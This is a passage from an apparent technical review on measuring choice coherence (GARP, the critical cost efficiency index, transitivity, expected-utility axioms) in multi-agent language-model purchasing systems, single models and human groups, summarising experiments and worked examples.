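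Afriat's proof also supplies a way to do the check. The investigator looks for a utility number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ that represents the value of extra money on that occasion. For any two purchases, the gain in utility from switching to the other bundle must be no greater than λ times the extra cost. In the example, switching would save 2 each time, so the conditions are:

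- u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁
- u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive, so no well-behaved utility function can explain the account's purchases.

### How large is the failure?

A chooser either passes or fails GARP, and almost any real chooser will fail given enough purchases. Researchers therefore usually report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. To calculate it, they shrink the budgets used in the comparisons, so that a bundle the chooser passed over counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The CCEI is the highest e, up to 1, below which no violation remains.

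In the two-agent example, the violation remains when e is 0.9, because each rejected bundle cost 8 and the reduced budget is 9. When e is 0.8, the reduced budget is 8 and neither rejected bundle is strictly cheaper, so the violation disappears and the account's CCEI is 0.8.

It is tempting to say that the account wastes 20 per cent of its money, and many empirical papers use this language. Echenique (2021) objects in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* that waste implies some goal that the chooser could have reached more cheaply, while a failure of GARP means that no utility function describes such a goal. Nor does the index measure how much cheaper the same bundles could have been. Echenique constructs two purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 for which swapping the bundles between the two occasions would have saved 35 per cent. (Swapping happens to save exactly 20 per cent in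 the example above.)

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index by interpreting it more carefully. A CCEI of 0.8 means there is a utility function by which every bundle bought was at least as good as any bundle more than 20 per cent cheaper. But under any well-behaved utility function, the chooser could have saved close to 20 per cent or more on at least one occasion without ending up worse off. The index does not measure how much the chooser could have saved on its spending as a whole. Echenique recommends this wording.

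His other objection, which matters more for groups, is that the CCEI depends on how severe the violations are and not on how often they occur. He imagines two shoppers, each with two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, and Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. A purchasing account that one agent controls nine times out of ten could therefore get the same score as one that two agents share equally.

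Other indices can distinguish such cases. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Houtman–Maks index, the largest share of the purchases that satisfies GARP on its own. Alice's is 0.9, because dropping one purchase leaves a consistent record, and Bob's is 0.5. Another index measures how much money a trader could extract from the violations.

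A score on any index may not carry over to other settings. Chen and colleagues measured how consistent 1,055 shoppers were in their supermarket purchases and in an experiment on risk, and found no correlation between the two scores. A purchasing system might likewise score well when buying office supplies but badly when buying insurance.

### The power of a test

Passing GARP is weak evidence of coherence if almost any chooser would pass. The power of a test is the chance that it detects an incoherent chooser. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) compares a shopper whose ten purchases satisfy GARP to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing every answer.

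The standard comparison is with simulated random choosers, an idea from Gary Becker in 1962 that Stephen Bronars developed in 1987. A computer picks a random point on each budget line from the real test and repeats this many times. The share of simulated choosers that fail GARP is the test's power against random choice. If random choosers average a CCEI of 0.95 on the same budgets, a group's score of 0.95 is not evidence of coherence.

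With the two budgets in the example, a random chooser fails only if each of its bundles would have been cheaper at the other prices. A third of each budget line meets that condition, so the chance of failure is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11 per cent. Raising the second budget from 10 to 18 makes the budget lines cross close to their ends, and the failure rate drops to about 3 per cent. At 21 the lines no longer cross, so no chooser can fail. With five purchases at each of the original prices, the failure rate for random choosers rises to 75 per cent, and with ten at each, it rises to 97 per cent.

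The two agents can also pass the test. If the second agent had bought at prices (1, 2) and the first at prices (2, 1), they would have bought (5, 2.5) and (2.5, 5). Each bundle would have cost 12.5 at the other prices, which is more than the budget, so neither purchase reveals a preference for its bundle over the other, and GARP holds. If the prices and the agents always alternated in this pattern, the account would pass however many purchases the investigator collected. Setting the prices in random order avoids this problem. If each agent were equally likely to make each purchase, one purchase at each pair of prices would reveal a violation 25 per cent of the time, and five at each would reveal one 94 per cent of the time.

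Random points on a budget line are also a rather undemanding comparison, since few real choosers are that erratic. Gauthier and colleagues cite a more realistic version from 2013, in which the simulated choosers draw from choices that real people made. For a multi-agent system, the investigator could record what each member buys when it acts alone and then simulate groups that pick the buyer at random. If most simulated groups pass, the fact that the real group passes is no evidence that anything in it reconciles the members' aims.

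Gauthier and colleagues also prove that, with enough randomly chosen budgets, a test will very probably detect any departure from utility maximisation above a chosen size. The number needed depends on how sharply purchases can change when prices change, which an investigator rarely knows. The proof also assumes that the chooser always buys the same bundle at the same prices and income, which is not true of a group whose members take turns choosing.

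### Testing a multi-agent system

When a person is tested, it is usually clear who is choosing and what they chose, but an investigator testing a multi-agent system has to make several decisions that can change the result.

Memory can distort the results. If the system remembers that it bought four units of good 1 yesterday, it may reasonably buy fewer today, and its purchases could fail GARP although its aims have not changed. It might also look up its earlier answers and repeat them, which would make it seem more coherent than it would be on fresh questions. Clearing every agent's memory between questions prevents both problems. It also ensures that each choice depends only on the current prices and income, a condition Andrews needs for a proof about the CCEI. The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one bought. Andrews proves that this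 has zero probability if the condition holds and the investigator draws prices at random from a continuous range. But clearing the memory also removes any process by which the group might notice a conflict with an earlier decision and correct it, so the results describe a series of fresh copies of the system rather than one group that deliberates over time.

The number of runs required is a practical obstacle. Wasson and colleagues avoided repetition by reading each model's probabilities for its first word directly. This doesn't work for a group that reaches its answer through discussion, because the discussion varies from run to run. Estimating a rate near 67 per cent to within about 9 percentage points takes 100 runs. With 20 runs, the margin is about 21 points. At 100 runs for each pair in each order, three suppliers require 600 runs of the whole system and ten suppliers require 9,000.

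Averaging repeated purchases can again hide the conflict between the agents. Suppose a random draw decides which of the two agents buys, and the investigator averages many runs at each price. The average bundle is (3.5, 3.25) at prices (1, 2) and (3.25, 3.5) at prices (2, 1). Each would cost 10.25 at the other prices, just over the budget, so the averages satisfy GARP and the CCEI is 1. To avoid this, the investigator can test the individual purchases and report the average only as a supplement.

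The investigator must also decide in advance what counts as the group's choice and how to treat cases where the group doesn't reach one. If the purchasing system required unanimity and the investigator discarded its deadlocks, there would be no cycle to count, and the system would look more transitive than one that voted.

The members' private answers are not always a good substitute for the final decision. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026), agents with different clinic roles rated the importance of patients' waiting time, staff idle time and overtime. Averaging their ratings preserved the differences between roles, while three rounds of deliberation sometimes erased or reversed them. Opinions on public questions seem to move less. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), committees of two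 or three agents debated 50 survey questions, and members kept their initial option in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Investigators can find out which pattern a given system follows by recording both the private answers and the final decision.

The group's membership also has to stay fixed. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on a panel of judges changed 18.5 per cent of the outcomes, compared with a panel with balanced families. Replacing one agent's model halfway through a test could therefore produce a cycle that combines the old group's choices with the new group's.

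Andrews recommends giving a language model one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. He cautions that it isn't clear whether a model's stated probabilities should cohere across roles, and he applies the same approach to purchases. A model that plays a cautious pensioner in one question and a gambler in the next can buy different investments without contradicting itself. He also cites work by Wen in which giving models expert personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology specialist, made their choices less likely to satisfy GARP.

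A multi-agent system gives its agents different roles by design, so conflicting answers from the cost agent and the security agent are not an error. Similarly, the purchases of the two agents that share an account are inconsistent only if someone treats the account as a single buyer. A fair test of the whole system therefore keeps its overall instructions the same across questions, lets the agents keep their separate roles, and examines only the decisions the system makes as a whole.

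### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have tested whether joint purchases by language-model agents satisfy GARP, or whether their joint choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The closest work is on groups of models that judge the quality of written answers.

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 650 questions with six answers each and asked for a verdict on every pair in both orders, for a total of 30 verdicts per question. They counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easier set and from a single model in the harder set. The table shows the average number of changes per question, so lower is better. It compares each panel or debate with a single judge, which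 is the panel's best member or, for debates, the same model without debate.

| Group | Easier, single judge | Easier, group | Harder, single judge | Harder, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three stronger models | 1.09 | 1.02 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Panel of three weaker models | 2.09 | 1.77 | 6.57 | 6.45 |
| Debate, Qwen3 4B | 1.95 | 5.11 | 5.85 | 10.05 |
| Debate, Qwen3 30B | 2.72 | 4.08 | 9.78 | 8.40 |

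Panels that combined separate verdicts did slightly better than their best member. Debate made the verdicts less consistent in three of four comparisons, and by a wide margin with the smaller model.

But these scores mostly reflect sensitivity to presentation order, not cycles. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict when the order changes, at least one has to be changed to make them consistent, even without a cycle. The paper reports how often this happened, and these reversals alone account for more than nine-tenths of every group's score. The panels' advantage and the debates' disadvantage are therefore mainly differences in this sensitivity. Cycles seem to have added little, perhaps because most judges recognise the same differences in quality between answers. There is no such common scale for comparing suppliers that trade cost against speed and security.

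Other work on panels of models tries to remove cycles instead of studying them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes several methods that combine judges' rankings or adjust their preferences until the result is transitive. These methods are sensible when the aim is a usable ranking. But a procedure that always outputs a ranking will pass a transitivity test regardless of the judges' verdicts, so an investigator would need the verdicts from before these methods were applied to learn whether the panel itself chooses consistently.

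## How coherent is a single language model?

If a group of three models prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in one of every ten sets of options, the cause may be how the group combines its votes, or each model may make the same kind of circular choices on its own. To find out which, an investigator has to put the same questions to one model alone. Researchers have run several coherence tests on single models, with scores ranging from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending on what the model is choosing between and how the question presents the options.

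### Spending a budget

Early scores were very high. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 randomly chosen sets of prices. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, payments to the chooser and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions of each version, GPT-3.5's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect. Americans who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The test had plenty of power, since 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

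A buyer could have earned the same score by always spending 50 points on each good, which satisfies GARP at any prices. But the utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices imply that it moved its spending towards whichever good was cheaper.

But the consistency depended on the format. The original prompts gave prices as the number of units that one point would buy. When the researchers instead gave the number of points that one unit would cost, which left the budgets unchanged, the average CCEI fell to 0.70 for sharing with a stranger and to about 0.9 for the other three versions. When they offered eleven preset bundles instead of letting the model divide its points freely, the average fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Human scores also fell, but by less.

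A test with two goods also reveals little about transitivity. Chen and colleagues cite a 1958 proof that, with only two goods, a buyer whose purchases are consistent in every pair must also be consistent over longer chains. Such a test therefore can't detect a chooser that is consistent on every pair of purchases but still prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Andrews adds that the experiment used rather few budgets, and that it would be easy to collect far more data from a language model than from people.

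Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used five quantities instead of two. Each answer consisted of five ratings of how acceptable certain acts are, such as withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings or using personal data without consent for the public good. In each of 161 rounds, the model had to pick one of 100 combinations of ratings that satisfied a budget-like constraint. A short list might leave out the combination that a consistent chooser would want, so Seror compared each model with random choosers that faced the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than at least 95 per cent of the random choosers. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have done this well by luck, so some of the seven probably had real structure in their answers. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choice at that level.

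Evidence is mixed on whether assigning a role makes a model less coherent. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to decide as an elderly person, a young child or someone with a college education, and its CCEI hardly changed. Wen, however, found that expert personas lower compliance with GARP. The two findings may be compatible. Age and schooling give little guidance on what to buy, and GPT-3.5's estimated preferences did not change with them either, whereas an expert role may introduce considerations whose weight varies from one budget to the next. Whether or not this explanation is right, the right baseline for a purchasing system is the model in its assigned role, because a score for the model without a role could overstate its coherence.

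### Gambles and reasoning

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a chooser ranks gambles by their expected utility if its preferences meet four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and some third prize to a coin toss between B and that same prize.

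Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested several families of models on all four axioms and measured the share of decisions that complied. Across families and sizes, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering complied more often than models that answered at once. The gap was so wide that the researchers called using non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded".

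Reasoning may raise the score by giving the model a formula for choosing. Tak and colleagues offered a small Qwen3 model choices between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning turned on, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff overtook the sure sum. Any chooser that ranks gambles by average payoff meets all four axioms. Reasoning might help less in choosing between suppliers that differ in cost, speed and security, because there is no agreed formula for weighing those factors.

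A model can also keep a good score when its choices change completely. The Qwen3 model almost never gambled when prompted to simulate fear, but when prompted to simulate anger, it gambled even where the average payoff was below the sure sum. Yet emotional prompts lowered compliance with the axioms only modestly. If a designer tells the security agent to be fearful and the cost agent to be bold, both could score well and still disagree about most gambles.

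### Moral wrongs and investment portfolios

Two further studies from 2026 looked at transitivity in models that answered without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues had models compare scenarios that violated seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety, across all 21 pairs of principles. Testing five models on six sets of scenarios in two orders gave 60 complete sets of choices. In 36 of these (60 per cent), the more probable answers to all 21 questions fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would do this about once in 416 attempts, so the choices clearly had some structure. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in only 8 sets (13 per cent), six of which came from GPT-5.2.

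In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order of the two scenarios in each question changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. With one set of scenarios, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. If the questions always present items in the order of some master list, a model that habitually chooses whichever option comes first will appear to rank the items in that order.

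Choices between investments look far more consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. When two of a model's choices implied a third, four models, including GPT-4o, always made the implied choice. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest, making it in 85.7 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random.

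The task explains part of the difference. A portfolio has two numbers, which a model can trade off at a steady rate. For the seven models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read, a formula with a single risk-aversion parameter explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another. Disloyalty and physical harm have no common scale, and neither do late deliveries and security breaches.

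The test method also affects the results. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and cancelled out the effect of position before looking for cycles. That effect was large. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95 per cent of the probability on average. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also shifted the odds between the original two. Neither effect reversed many clear preferences, so the researchers conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. The instability shows when two options are close, as they often are for a buyer comparing shortlisted suppliers.

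### One ranking or several?

A common way to summarise a model's choices is to fit a utility function and treat whatever does not fit as noise, as Mazeika and colleagues (2025) did in *Utility Engineering*. Their method assumes one fixed value for each option plus random error, so it attributes every preference cycle to that error.

Chawla and colleagues tested that assumption on seven open-weight models with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks compared 50 items in every possible pairing, for 1,225 pairs per task. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

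For each combination of wording and order, the researchers compared the language models' violations of strong stochastic transitivity with those of simulated choosers that have one ranking. The language models' violations were larger in every condition they report. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. The excess ranged from 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, so some of the departures are detectable but too small to matter much. The simulation relies on an approximation that works best when the items' values are close together, which slightly weakens the claim to have ruled out every single ranking with independent noise.

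Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with several rankings. For each answer, it draws one of up to five lists of scores, and each list has a fixed chance of being the one drawn. With probability α, it then tosses a coin. Otherwise it uses the scores on the list. If items i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the chance of choosing i is:

α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The effective number of rankings depends on how evenly probability is spread across them. Two equally likely rankings count as 2.0, and two with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent count as 1.4. The table gives this number for each task, and its last column gives the excess violations on the moral dilemmas, in percentage points.

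| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives | Excess violations, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
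| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* | 8.6 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' own checks for reliability.)

A single ranking fits Gemma 4 31B's answers on three of the four tasks. On the moral dilemmas, the model protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues applied the same method to human answers and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59 per cent, resembled Gemma's.

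Yet the first test also rejected a single noisy ranking for Gemma 4, and Gemma's excess violations on the moral dilemmas are larger than those of GPT-OSS, which supposedly has almost four rankings. Across the seven models, the number of rankings is not clearly related to the size of the violations. Something other than a mixture must explain at least Gemma's violations. Chawla and colleagues mention two possible explanations. A chooser may compare different pairs on different dimensions, or its errors on related questions may be correlated.

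When the researchers fitted the mixture to four-fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest, its predictive advantage over a single ranking was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. The advantage was small or absent on jokes and city populations, although the table lists several rankings for most of the models on those topics too.

One model's choices look like a committee's if an outsider can predict them fairly well by imagining several members, each with a ranking of the options, and picking one member at random to answer each time. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts" and suggest that it arises because models learn from millions of writers with incompatible values. But they warn in a footnote that the rankings are an as-if description of behaviour and imply nothing about the mechanism inside the model. They have no independent evidence that the separate rankings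 exist.

The factual tasks show why the warning matters. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. A single model with unreliable information about Denver's size is a simpler explanation than a committee whose members disagree about it. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual results to confusion and the moral results to competing values, but their method returns the same kind of number in both cases and cannot distinguish confusion from competing values.

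The results from Wasson and colleagues also count against the committee explanation. They tested whether any mixture of rankings, including the kind Chawla and colleagues use, could produce each of 60 sets of moral choices, and only 13 sets passed. This is not a direct refutation, because the two studies used different models and questions, but it does show that a mixture could predict choices better than a single ranking and still be wrong. Another problem is that Chawla and colleagues estimated the number of rankings from answers pooled over all the wordings and both orders. Half the wordings on the joke task told the model to play a comedian, so one "member" of the committee could just be the model's response to that instruction.

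### Does next-word prediction rule out coherence?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models are incoherent because of how they work. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, then outputs the most likely one or draws one at random according to those probabilities, whereas a rational agent picks the option that best satisfies its desires, given its beliefs. Goldstein holds that these tasks have different structures, so a system that performs the first will not reliably succeed at the second.

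His example has a model that divides its probability among four rankings of three actions:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

If a user asks the model to choose between A and B, its most likely answer is A, because the rankings that favour A have a total probability of 60 per cent. By the same arithmetic, its most likely answer is B when choosing between B and C, and C when choosing between C and A. This is Condorcet's paradox, with probabilities in place of votes.

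The argument rests on two assumptions. The first, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the model's answers to different questions all derive from one underlying set of probabilities. The second is that the model is sufficiently uncertain. Goldstein expects training to keep it uncertain, because a model that predicts human text well has to assign probability to many different continuations.

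Goldstein concludes that intransitive preferences are guaranteed, but his example only shows that they are possible. If every way of dividing the probability among the six rankings of three actions is equally likely, the most likely answers form a cycle in 1 case out of 16. He also says that a model that draws its answers at random becomes intransitive as soon as two rankings have some probability. This is false for rankings such as A, B, C and B, A, C, which differ only in the order of A and B. The model's answers about A and B would vary between runs, but no single round of three answers could form a cycle.

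A model's uncertainty can also depend on how much it values each option. Suppose a model gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, and chooses between any two of them in proportion to their weights. It picks A over B 67 per cent of the time, B over C 67 per cent of the time and A over C 80 per cent of the time. It meets both of Goldstein's assumptions, since a single probability distribution over the six rankings produces all three figures, but its most likely answers never form a cycle. Buchanan and Foster point out that the standard rule for turning a model's internal scores into word probabilities has this form, so the choices will be transitive if each option keeps the same score from one question to the next. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose with a preset degree of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. Goldstein mentions choosers like this in a footnote and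 leaves them for further research.

The newer experiments cast more doubt on Goldstein's first assumption, semantic coherence, than on his conclusion. For choices between pairs, semantic coherence means that some mixture of rankings could produce all the probabilities. Wasson and colleagues tested this condition, and 47 of their 60 sets failed it. Models do choose in circles, but often because the order of the options changes the answer, which is a different fault from the one Goldstein describes. Four of the models in the portfolio experiment produced no cycles, though. His argument still supports a narrower claim, that if a model does spread its probability over conflicting rankings, having it output the most likely word will not reconcile them.

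Goldstein concedes that a model can avoid contradicting its earlier answers if they stay in the conversation, because it can take them into account. He suggests that any agent would then belong to the conversation and disappear when it ended. On this view, three agents that share a transcript could be more consistent with one another than a single model is across three fresh conversations.

### Asking the same question again

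Single models also change their answers between identical runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4, given a two-option question about being disconnected, switched between the options on almost every run. This was one of the most variable questions in the set, so it is an extreme case and doesn't show how common the problem is.

Whether more capable models are more consistent depends on the measure. *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a consistent tendency towards the wrong answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows that this measure can get worse as a model improves. If a model answers correctly in 99 runs out of 100, its usual answer is right, so all of its remaining error counts as variation and it scores close to 1, the worst possible score. A model that gives the same wrong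 answer every time scores 0. On hard exam questions, the largest model scored higher than the smallest in two of three model families, but four other measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest model in all three. These results suggest that larger models answer more consistently, at least where there is a right answer.

A steady model can still be incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to separate noise from real inconsistency in a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of snow at 40 per cent, and the chance of a late delivery at 50 per cent if it snows and 20 per cent if it does not. The overall chance of a late delivery should then be 32 per cent. The method is to ask for all these figures in three wordings. If the model's overall figure is sometimes above and sometimes below the total implied by its other figures, the problem is noise. If it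 misses in the same direction under every wording, the model's judgments really are inconsistent.

Taking the majority of many answers reduces noise, but it can also make cycles more likely. The model with weights of 4, 2 and 1 and the one in Goldstein's table show this when both draw their answers at random. If each answers the three questions once, the first produces a cycle 18 per cent of the time and the second 28 per cent. If each answers every question 101 times and the majority is taken, the first almost never produces a cycle, while the second does so about 94 per cent of the time. Taking the majority removes cycles caused by accidental slips, but makes those caused by an underlying conflict between rankings more consistent.

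Pooling answers to different questions can also hide inconsistency, as it did with Gemini's moral choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a single moral ranking, but for three of those four, it matched none that the model had shown in any individual set. Voting also pools answers, which affects the baseline for a group that votes. A majority vote among three agents can cancel out one agent's slip, so the fair comparison is with the majority of three separate answers from one model, given the same instructions and the same order of options.

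## Are groups more consistent than their members?

Economists have been giving individuals and small groups the same coherence tests since the 1990s. Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, had people choose between gambles, both alone and in pairs, and checked whether the choices fitted expected utility theory. The pairs were inconsistent in almost the same way as individuals. Working in a pair also did not make people more consistent in their own choices, with one exception.

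The test was the common ratio problem, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, used this version at the University of Bonn:

| Question | Chance of winning 600 | Chance of winning 320 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 15% |

A chooser that maximises expected utility must choose the same prize in all four questions. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the chooser picks the 600 in question 1 when 0.6 × u(600) is greater than 0.9 × u(320), which means u(320) is less than two-thirds of u(600). In each of the other questions, both chances are smaller by the same factor, so the condition is the same. But many people choose the 320 when the chances are high and the 600 when they are low, perhaps because 90 per cent seems much better than 60 while 15 seems hardly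 better than 10.

Kuon and colleagues gave 16 individuals and 16 teams of three two sets of these questions, along with two other tests. In a pricing test, participants chose between two gambles and later named a selling price for each. They were inconsistent if they put the higher price on the gamble they had rejected. A framing test presented the same final amounts as gains and then as losses. For example, participants chose between a certain 300 and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of 500 and a 60 per cent chance of 250. In the other version, they started with 500 and chose between a certain loss of 200 and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 60 per cent chance of losing 250.

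| Test | Fully consistent individuals (of 16) | Fully consistent teams (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio | 4 | 2 |
| Choosing and pricing | 5 | 1 |
| Gains and losses | 4 | 12 |

The teams were clearly better only on the framing test, perhaps because only one member has to add up the amounts and notice they are the same. The samples are too small to show that teams were worse on the other two tests.

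The teams also traded risk against return better. In half of the 16 choices, one gamble had both the higher average payoff and the lower risk, such as a 40 per cent chance of 500 compared with a 30 per cent chance of 640. Teams took the better gamble 73 per cent of the time and individuals 56 per cent. Majority voting does not explain the gap, because simulated teams that voted using the individuals' answers took the better gamble only 57 per cent of the time. Video recordings suggested that a single member could often talk the team out of a gamble that added risk without raising the average payoff. This improvement is not a gain in coherence, however, because someone who enjoys long shots can prefer the chance of 640 and still maximise a utility function.

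### Separating discussion from voting

A group can answer differently from its members because discussion has changed their minds or because a vote combines their answers. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues designed an experiment to measure these effects separately (*Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, 2016).

The experiment divided 156 students into 52 sets of three. Everyone chose between gambles alone in the first and third rounds. In the second round, 21 groups talked and then decided by majority, 18 groups talked and had to agree unanimously, and the students in the other 13 sets chose alone again, which showed how much people improved with practice. To isolate the effect of voting, the researchers also counted each group's first-round answers as votes. If the real group then chose differently from this simulated vote by more than practice could explain, discussion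 was the likely cause. If discussion had really changed people's minds, the change should also have lasted into the third round.

One task tested stochastic dominance. A gamble dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some amount. Anyone who wants more money should then choose it, however cautious or bold they are. The students saw gambles like these, with payoffs that depended on the roll of a 20-sided die:

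| Gamble | €35 | €30 | €10 | €5 | €0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | – | 15% | 60% |
| B | 25% | – | 10% | 5% | 60% |

B matches A except that it pays €35 where A pays €30, and €10 on two of the three die faces where A pays €5. But the layout hid this, and a student who looked only at the prizes would see 35, 30 and 5 for A and 35, 10 and 5 for B, and might well pick A.

The other tasks were the common ratio problem and the common consequence problem, both from Allais. In one version of the common consequence problem, students first chose between €8 for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of €25, a 60 per cent chance of €8 and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. They then chose between a 40 per cent chance of €8 and a 20 per cent chance of €25. The second question is the first with a 60 per cent chance of €8 removed from both options. With the utility of nothing again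 set at 0, the safer option is better in both questions if u(8) is more than half of u(25), and worse in both if it is less. Choosing the safer option in one question and the riskier option in the other therefore violates expected utility theory.

The table shows the percentage of choices that broke the rule in each task. For the two Allais problems, this is the percentage of answer pairs that switched between safe and risky.

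| Task | Group rule | Alone, before | Simulated vote | Real group | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Majority | 57 | 58 | 36 | 38 |
| Dominance | Unanimity | 69 | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| Common consequence | Majority | 51 | 55 | 48 | 52 |
| Common consequence | Unanimity | 53 | 64 | 35 | 53 |
| Common ratio | Majority | 50 | 57 | 58 | 50 |
| Common ratio | Unanimity | 53 | 67 | 61 | 55 |

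Groups violated dominance much less often than their members had, and the members kept most or all of the improvement when they chose alone again. Some of the improvement came from practice, since violations also fell among students who never joined a group, from 57 per cent to 51 and then 44. Baillon and colleagues credit both voting and discussion for the rest, but most students started with the wrong answer, so a vote on their original answers would have slightly increased violations. The rest of the improvement depended on whether someone in the group put forward an argument based on dominance, which happened in nearly 40 per cent of groups. The other groups did no better than students working alone. In the majority-rule groups, students who heard the argument had already done better in the first round, so it may have come up where people were close to seeing it anyway.

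On the common ratio problem, groups broke the rule more often than their members had, and the simulated votes account for nearly all the increase. Members returned to roughly their old rates afterwards, so discussion had no lasting effect. The common consequence results are less clear. Violations in the unanimous groups fell to 35 per cent, far below the simulated vote, but they also fell by ten points among students who stayed alone. With only 18 groups, the effect of discussion was not statistically reliable, and it had disappeared by the third round.

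### How a vote can add inconsistency

Baillon and colleagues give an example of how voting can make groups less consistent than their members. Suppose 30 per cent of people always play safe, 30 per cent always take the risk, and 40 per cent play safe in the first question and take the risk in the second, which violates expected utility theory. Then 60 per cent of people are consistent. Now suppose three people drawn at random decide each question by majority vote. The group takes the risk in both questions if at least two members always take the risk, which has a probability of 21.6 per cent. It plays safe in both if at least two members always play safe, which has the same probability. The remaining 56.8 per cent of groups switch from safe to risky and violate the theory.

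The simplest such group has one member of each kind. It votes 2–1 for safety and then 2–1 for risk, although two of its three members are consistent. A different pair of members forms the majority each time, as in the purchasing agents' vote on whether to sign with supplier B.

Discussion could in principle fix this. It worked for dominance because one member can show the others that B pays more, which settles the question for anyone who wants more money. Psychologists call tasks with a demonstrably correct answer intellective and tasks without one judgmental. No argument of this kind shows a cautious person that choosing a certain €8 is wrong. A member could still have pointed out that the group's two answers conflicted, but the experiment presented the questions in random order, and the two halves of a problem were sometimes far apart, so some groups may never have noticed the conflict.

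### Closer to game theory is not the same as more coherent

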